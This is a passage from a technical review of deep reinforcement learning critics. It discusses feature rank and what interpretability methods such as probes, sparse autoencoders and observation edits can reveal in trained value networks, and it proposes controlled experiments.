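The imitation loss doesn't train the critic, so it could affect the critic only through the data. Islam and colleagues write that they "believe" the lower rank directly caused the smaller gap. But a critic rarely trained on successful trajectories would have trouble recognizing them even if its features kept their full rank.

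### Redundant features and rank in actors

Other recent results conflict on whether agents benefit from using more directions. *R2R2* (Song, Lee et al., 2026) studies agents that make 20 updates per environment step. Each agent has an encoder that turns the state into a vector and a second network that predicts the next state's vector. R2R2 penalizes the encoder if two entries of its output are correlated or an entry varies too little across a batch.

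At 20 updates per step, this improved the TD7 algorithm's score by about 22%. On a harder set of seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks, the score rose from 1.02 to 1.32. These results support the idea that redundant features hurt agents that reuse their data heavily. However, the penalty acts on the encoder, not on the critic's last hidden layer, so the gains can't be attributed to a higher critic rank.

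Song and colleagues don't subtract the mean before computing correlations because, they argue, centring would remove the constant eigenvector of the transition matrix. This argument is less convincing than their scores, because a centred correlation penalty would only ignore the constant part of the features, which the critic would still receive.

Tommaselli and colleagues report a contrasting result for walking robots, but it concerns actors, not critics. They increased the number of passes PPO makes through each batch from five to ten. In SimBa, a network design with normalization and residual connections, the actor's feature rank rose by about 25%, but its reward did not improve. *No Representation, No Trust* found that more passes made actors lose rank faster, so the same change can move rank in either direction.

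SimBa actors had a higher feature rank than plain networks on all three simulated robots. With SimBa actors, the four-legged robot Spot had about half as much joint jitter and followed speed commands at least as well. Higher rank may therefore accompany qualities that a comparison of returns would miss. But the two designs differ in several ways, and the study doesn't show that higher rank made the movement smoother.

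### What rank can diagnose

Rank is most useful for comparing critics with the same architecture, loss, data and training length. Gulcehre and colleagues tested it as a way to choose a learning rate for offline DQN without running the agents. They picked either the network with the highest rank or the one with the fewest dead units, then measured how far its performance fell short of the best available. Lower scores are better in the table, although the paper's definition reverses the scale.

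| Training length | Highest rank | Fewest dead units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million steps | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.11 |
| 20 million steps | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Rank was the better guide after 2 million steps, and dead units were the better one after 20 million, when rank had become very low for most learning rates. Someone without results from similar agents would not know which measure to use.

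A rank near 1 well after learning has begun is a serious warning, especially if most units are dead. A moderate fall in rank is much weaker evidence of harm, since Gulcehre and colleagues found poor performance only at severely low ranks when they varied the learning rate and batch size. Bu and colleagues' results suggest that it is also useful to track the size of the predictions. None of these measurements shows which distinctions the features have lost.

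### An experiment on rank alone

To test whether low rank causes harm, we would have to change the rank while keeping the loss, the data and the current predictions the same. One way is to take an offline DQN critic whose rank and returns have both collapsed, make three copies, and give each copy the same number of extra features:

- The first copy gets fixed mixtures of its existing features, which add no new directions.
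- The second gets the outputs of a frozen random network, which add directions unrelated to the task.
- The third gets the features of a frozen earlier version of the same critic, from before the collapse.

The extra features should have the same average size in every copy, and their readout weights should start at zero so that the predictions don't change at first. No gradient should pass back through the extra features. All three copies would then train on the same stored batches in the same order, and the experimenter would test their policies without adding new data.

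If the second copy recovered and the first did not, the number of directions would matter in itself. If only the third recovered, the critic would have needed the specific distinctions it had lost, and low rank would have been only a rough sign that they were missing. If all three recovered equally, the extra readout weights would be the likely cause. If none recovered, the damage would probably lie outside the feature span, for example in the targets.

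The reverse test would start with two copies of a healthy critic. The experimenter would remove directions that the readout relies on from the first copy, and the same number of equally large directions that it hardly uses from the second. Both copies would lose the same amount of rank, so if only the first got worse, even after further training, the harm would come from losing particular information rather than from low rank itself.

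## What an interpreter can expect to find in a trained critic

Rank measures how many directions a critic's features use, but not what those directions represent. The theory of value prediction suggests five things that an interpreter might find in a trained critic.

| Possible finding | What the theory implies | Evidence from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| A direction that tracks value | Required if the critic is accurate and has one output | Observed, but in actors too |
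| Coordinates that vary slowly along trajectories | Favored by TD with many cumulants and few features | Mixed |
| Similar features for states of similar value | Required only if there are very few features | Depends on the activation function |
| Weak coding of distinctions that no prediction needs | Allowed but not required | Partly observed |
| No neurons with a special role | True of the value objective alone | Some networks do have special neurons |

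### A direction that tracks value

If a critic has one output, its readout weights form a direction that tracks the predicted value exactly. DQN has one such direction per action. Its predicted value for a state is the largest of the outputs, so no single direction has to track that value.

Even an untrained critic has a direction, w, that tracks its own meaningless predictions, so finding w with a linear probe would not be a discovery. An interpreter learns more by measuring how closely that direction follows observed returns and by checking whether an earlier layer has a similar one, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

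*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compares agents whose actor and critic share features with agents that learn separate features for each. It estimates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in the features of PPO agents on ProcGen changed from shared to separate features.

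| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| The observed return | +37% | +41% |
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |
| The action taken between two observations | +23% | −48% |

The critic's features carried more information about returns, as expected. But the actor's features gained almost as much, even though the separate actor never had to predict values.

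Networks trained for other purposes can also contain value information. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) describes a linear probe that estimates value from a language model's hidden states and measures of the model's uncertainty. For Qwen3-4B, the estimates correlated with the target at 0.83, and none of the nonlinear probes tested did better. Finding a value direction in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network was trained as a critic.

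### Slow coordinates

TD with many cumulants and few features favors the top eigenvectors of the transition matrix P, which change slowly as the agent moves. But an ordinary value function also changes slowly. If a step brings no reward, V(s) equals γ times the expected next value, so with γ = 0.99, a positive value rises by only about 1% on average. A slowly changing coordinate may therefore just represent value, and an interpreter should remove the part that value explains before attributing the coordinate to the eigenvectors.

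The 324% increase in Garcin and colleagues' table seems to support slow coordinates, though the only one involved may be the identity of the level, which stays the same for a whole episode. Consecutive observations always come from the same level, while randomly paired ones often don't, so features that identify the level would help to recognize consecutive pairs even if they contained nothing about movement within it. Comparing only pairs from the same level would show whether the critic also represents slower and faster changes within a level.

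Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a property closer to slowness. They trained DQN agents to reach a goal in a maze, which the agents saw as a 15 × 15 image. They obtained 150 sets of features by varying the activation function, the auxiliary task and the random seed. They then froze each set and trained a new value network on it for each of 173 goal positions.

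One of the six properties they measured is dynamics awareness, defined as

1 − (average feature distance between consecutive states) / (average feature distance between random pairs of states).

In the four-cell corridor with a randomly moving agent, the eigenvector that changes steadily from one end to the other scores 0.41, the one that changes sign at every step scores −0.41, and a lookup table with a separate feature for each cell scores exactly 0.

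The maze features that worked best for new goals had medium to high dynamics awareness. Wang and colleagues also trained Rainbow on three Atari games for 200 million frames and compared its features before and after training. Dynamics awareness rose in Freeway but fell substantially in Space Invaders and Breakout, where it was already high before training. Random networks tend to give similar images similar features, and consecutive frames usually look alike. Some slow coordinates can therefore exist before training, and value learning can weaken them.

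These measurements don't test the eigenvector theorem directly, because the policy changed during training and, in the maze, two more hidden layers separated the measured features from the value output.

### Similar values and similar features

For a linear readout with weights w, the difference between two predictions satisfies

|V̂(s) − V̂(s′)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖,

where φ(s) is the feature vector of state s. States with nearly equal features therefore get nearly equal predictions, unless the weights are very large. Echchahed and Castro list this kind of continuity among the desirable properties of a representation.

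Two states can have the same predicted value but very different features, as long as the difference between their features is perpendicular to the weight vector w. With a single feature and a nonzero weight, equal predictions imply equal features, but with 512 features, two states can differ in 511 dimensions while the prediction stays the same.

Garcin and colleagues define an optimal representation as one that uses the fewest distinct feature vectors without increasing the loss. An optimal critic therefore gives all states of equal value the same features. Ordinary training doesn't minimize the number of distinct feature vectors, so real critics don't necessarily give these states the same features. Garcin and colleagues also tested MICo, an auxiliary loss that arranges features partly by differences in value. It usually increased the features' information about value, which suggests that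 ordinary training alone doesn't organize features by value as fully as possible.

Wang and colleagues call visualization the most common way to examine learned features. Their examples include *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih and colleagues, 2015) and *Graying the Black Box* (Zahavy and colleagues, 2016), both on DQN. A two-dimensional plot of hundreds of features has to distort some of the distances between states. A cluster of states with similar values can suggest that their features are similar, but it doesn't show whether training made the features similar or the states already looked alike.

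Wang and colleagues compared the distance between two states' values with the distance between their features, after scaling both. They call features "diverse" if states with similar values can still have distant features. Diversity was low to medium in networks with rectifier units and high in networks with the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which turns each number into 20 mostly inactive features. All of these agents learned from the same value objective, so how closely features follow value depends heavily on the architecture.

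The clearest form of the prediction is that a critic merges states with equal values, but the diversity measure can't detect this merging. The measure is 1 minus the average ratio of value distance to feature distance. If two states have exactly equal values, that ratio is zero whether their features are identical or far apart.

### Distinctions that no prediction needs

An example from Garcin and colleagues shows how little a critic may need to represent. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns rewards for correct decisions, and the episode ends if it accepts a defective part.

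Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and γ = ½. With three parts left, the optimal policy has a value of 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75, whether or not the current part is defective. A critic can predict V from just the number of parts left, but the actor must detect whether the current part is defective.

A critic that predicts Q does need to represent the defect. If the part is defective, rejecting it is worth 1.75 and accepting it is worth 0. Even a V critic may need to represent the defect if the policy is imperfect, because if the agent often accepts defective parts, the value is lower when the part is defective. An interpreter should check whether the critic predicts Q or V, and which policy it evaluated, before looking for a distinction it may not represent.

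The 48% fall in Garcin and colleagues' table fits this reasoning, since predicting V doesn't require recovering which action the agent took. But it shows only that separate critic features contain less information about that action than features shared with an actor do. The critic also gained information about the level, which can help it predict value because a state's value depends on what lies ahead in its level. A critic can also fit its training returns by memorizing levels.

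Wang and colleagues' experiments with new goals show that features can contain a distinction that is hard to use. No pre-trained features did better than learning from scratch when the new value function was a linear readout of the frozen features, but many did when it was a small nonlinear network. Someone using only linear probes might conclude that such features lack information that a nonlinear readout can recover.

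Feature quality also depended on what the agents were trained to predict. Features pre-trained with rectifier units and no auxiliary task did worse on average than learning from scratch, even with a nonlinear value network. The best rectifier features came from agents that also predicted values for five other goals. This fits the expectation that training on a value task preserves the distinctions needed for that task, although the same extra task made FTA features worse.

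### Neurons without a special role

The value objective alone doesn't give individual neurons meanings, because the readout can adjust to any invertible mixture of the features. However, the architecture and the optimizer can make particular neurons special.

In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained PPO agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. On a deterministic version of Pong, the next layer used only 1 to 3 of its 64 units, compared with 55 to 64 when the convolutional layers could also learn. Removing the active units reduced play to the level of random actions, and Norton found the same effect across four games.

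The objective was the same with frozen and trainable layers, so value prediction alone can't explain why a few neurons became so important. The ablations measured how well the agents played, not how accurately they predicted values, so the results don't show what those neurons contributed to a critic.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Garcin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had put relatively little work into understanding the features that agents learn. More recent studies with interpretability tools seem to concentrate on policies and language models rather than critics:

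- *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to look for human-defined concepts in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.
- *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a policy's features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original. This one also has to predict the agent's action scores from the list, which favors information relevant to behavior.
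- *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) combines a sparse autoencoder with steering, which fixes one of the autoencoder's features at a large value while the robot's policy runs. This tests whether the policy uses the feature.

These methods support different claims. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that a successful probe shows that a variable is decodable, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder finds one description of the features, but there may be others. Automated scores for how well a description fits a feature can be high even for random structure. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), sparse autoencoder features do not consistently outperform simple linear baselines in probing.

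Adding a vector v to the features in a critic's last layer changes the prediction by exactly w·v, where w is the vector of readout weights, so we can calculate the effect of an intervention there without running an experiment. For example, suppose the hall has features (1, 1), the room has features (0, 2), and the weights are (0, 1). The first feature distinguishes the hall from the room, but setting it to zero changes neither prediction. Interventions are more informative in earlier layers, where the effect passes through nonlinear units, or when the features must support a new readout.

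### Variables left over from the input

A variable can be decodable from a critic even if value learning did not put it there. A random linear layer with at least as many outputs as inputs almost always preserves every linear function of its input. If the input shows the color of the walls, a probe can recover the color from the layer's output before the layer is trained. Rectifier units lose some information, but a wide random layer can still preserve much of it.

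In Norton's experiments, two agents with frozen random convolutional layers reached expert scores on Pong, so those layers must have preserved enough information to play well. But Wang and colleagues' random features were poor inputs for a new value network. This may be partly because their random layers for the maze had 32 or 640 outputs, compared with 3,136 in Norton's network.

Value learning may also leave most of the initial features in place. In Lyle and Rowland's idealized equations, features move only along the readout weights w. If w keeps its direction in a critic with one output and 512 features, the features never change in the other 511 directions. In a real network, w changes direction and all states share the same weights, so features can change in more directions. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, can also erase some of the initial features. But training to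 predict one number does little to remove distinctions that don't harm the prediction.

The data can also increase decodability. When Garcin and colleagues gave the actor its own network, the observations it collected contained more information about returns, but the share that the actor's features captured did not change significantly. This suggests that the actor's 37% gain came from different data rather than a better ability to extract value.

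### Looking for a world model by editing observations

Changing a critic's input tests what the critic depends on more directly than probing its features does. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applies this method to an agent trained with PPO in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes.

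Naderi and colleagues trained one agent for 10 billion steps and collected 10,000 episodes. They then edited individual parts of its observations and checked whether the critic's predictions followed the order expected from the game's rules.

| Edit | Expected result | Cases in which it held |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the inventories of an early and a late state | The late inventory lowers the value of both states | 89.1% of 10,000 |
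| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both | The value is highest with both present | 95.6% of 3,483 |
| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe or both | The value is highest with both present | 87.7% of 6,567 |
| Replace a ripe plant with an unripe one | The ripe plant has the higher value | 99.3% of 1,883 |
| Remove the water and vary health and thirst | Water adds most value when health and drink are low | 82.3% of 9,473 |
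| Remove the cows and vary health and hunger | Cows add most value when health and food are low | 83.2% of 9,692 |

The inventory result makes sense because each achievement gives a reward only once and the agent has no memory of what it has already done. Its inventory is a visible sign of past achievements, so a fuller inventory usually means that less reward remains.

These edits are good evidence that the predictions depend on the edited objects. Naderi and colleagues also conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning that it has internalized how the environment works, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

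A critic can pass the diamond test without any rule that connects diamonds with pickaxes. If it adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe, the four cases have values of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the case with both is highest. To show that the critic combines the two facts, a test would have to find that the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present than when it is absent. This may well be true, since extra inventory items usually lower the predictions, but the 95.6% success rate alone isn't enough to establish it. The water and food tests are stronger because they compare how much a resource adds under different conditions.

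The diamond states also came from the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond. The agent was already facing the diamond and holding the pickaxe, so a network that predicted only the next reward could have passed the test. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't cover whether a distant diamond is reachable. The test's success rate rose during training once the agent became good at collecting diamonds, as we would expect if the critic learned the combination from the reward.

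More fundamentally, an accurate value function doesn't always determine the environment's dynamics. Suppose a hall leads to one of two rooms, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With γ = ½, the hall has a value of 1 and each room has a value of 2, whatever the probability of reaching each room. If the second room stopped giving rewards, the hall's value would depend on that probability. The original value function doesn't contain this probability, which a reusable model of the dynamics would include.

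Value predictions also depend on the rewards and the policy. In 69% of the collected episodes, the Crafter agent ended the game by walking into lava. Dying in lava carried no penalty, while staying alive risked losing health, and the reward for any later recovery was discounted. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, this behavior stopped. Lava had the same effect on the agent's body in both games, so the penalty would change the values without requiring a different model of the dynamics.

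A better test for a world model would keep the same objects visible but block the path to the diamond. A critic that represented the route should then lower its prediction. Another test would freeze the critic's features, train a new readout on them for a different reward, and compare it with readouts trained on an untrained network's features and on the raw observation. If the critic's readout did clearly better on many unfamiliar rewards, that would suggest its features contain reusable information about the dynamics.

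### A test with matched critics

To find out what value learning contributes, we would have to train critics on the same data from the same policy and vary only their targets. The environment should have a known, non-symmetric P, such as a set of rooms with one-way doors. The observations should also include a variable that affects neither rewards nor movement, such as a wall color chosen at random for each episode.

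Each of ten starting networks would provide six copies:

- an untrained network;
- a critic trained by TD on the real reward;
- a critic trained by Monte Carlo regression on the same reward;
- a TD critic with a set of auxiliary cumulants;
- a Monte Carlo critic with the same cumulants;
- a network trained to fit a fixed random function of the state.

All trained copies would use the same batches in the same order. The experimenter would run the comparison with both a wide last layer and one too narrow to fit all the cumulants' values exactly. Since TD and Monte Carlo regression learn at different speeds, it would help to compare the critics at equal prediction error as well as after equal numbers of updates.

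The test would measure all features on one fixed set of n states. After centring the features, take the top k left singular vectors of two feature matrices as the columns of U and U′. Their overlap is

(sum of the squared entries of UᵀU′) / k.

The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces is 1 if they are the same and about k/n if they are unrelated, where n is the number of states. With ten directions and 1,000 states, chance overlap is about 0.01. Without centring, a constant component common to all the critics could make them look more alike than they are. The environment must be large enough for the theories to make clearly different predictions. In the one-way hall and room, the top eigenvector and the top singular vector have an uncentred overlap of 0.95, so they could hardly be distinguished by measurement.

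Critics with the same starting weights may overlap because training left parts of them unchanged. The experimenter should therefore also compare critics with different starting weights. If TD critics from different starts resembled one another more than they resembled Monte Carlo critics, the training rule would be the likely reason. The TD critics' subspaces should then also lie closer to the top eigenvectors of P than the Monte Carlo critics' subspaces do.

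The experimenter would use probes to test whether each network encodes the wall color, the agent's location and any variables needed only for the cumulants. In an earlier layer, the experimenter would replace a state's component along a direction with that of another state and record the change in predicted value. As a control, the experimenter would make changes of equal size along random directions. In the last layer, the experimenter would remove a direction and fit a new readout to the values of a reward the network was not trained on.

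| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A variable is just as decodable in the untrained network | It is left over from the input or the initialization |
| It becomes more decodable in every trained network | Training this architecture on almost any target brings it out |
| It becomes more decodable only in the value critics, and changing it alters their predictions | Value learning strengthened it and the critics use it |
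| It becomes more decodable only with the cumulants, and changing it alters only the auxiliary predictions | The auxiliary tasks produced it |
| Removing it affects only readouts for unfamiliar rewards | It is available for new tasks but the current prediction doesn't use it |
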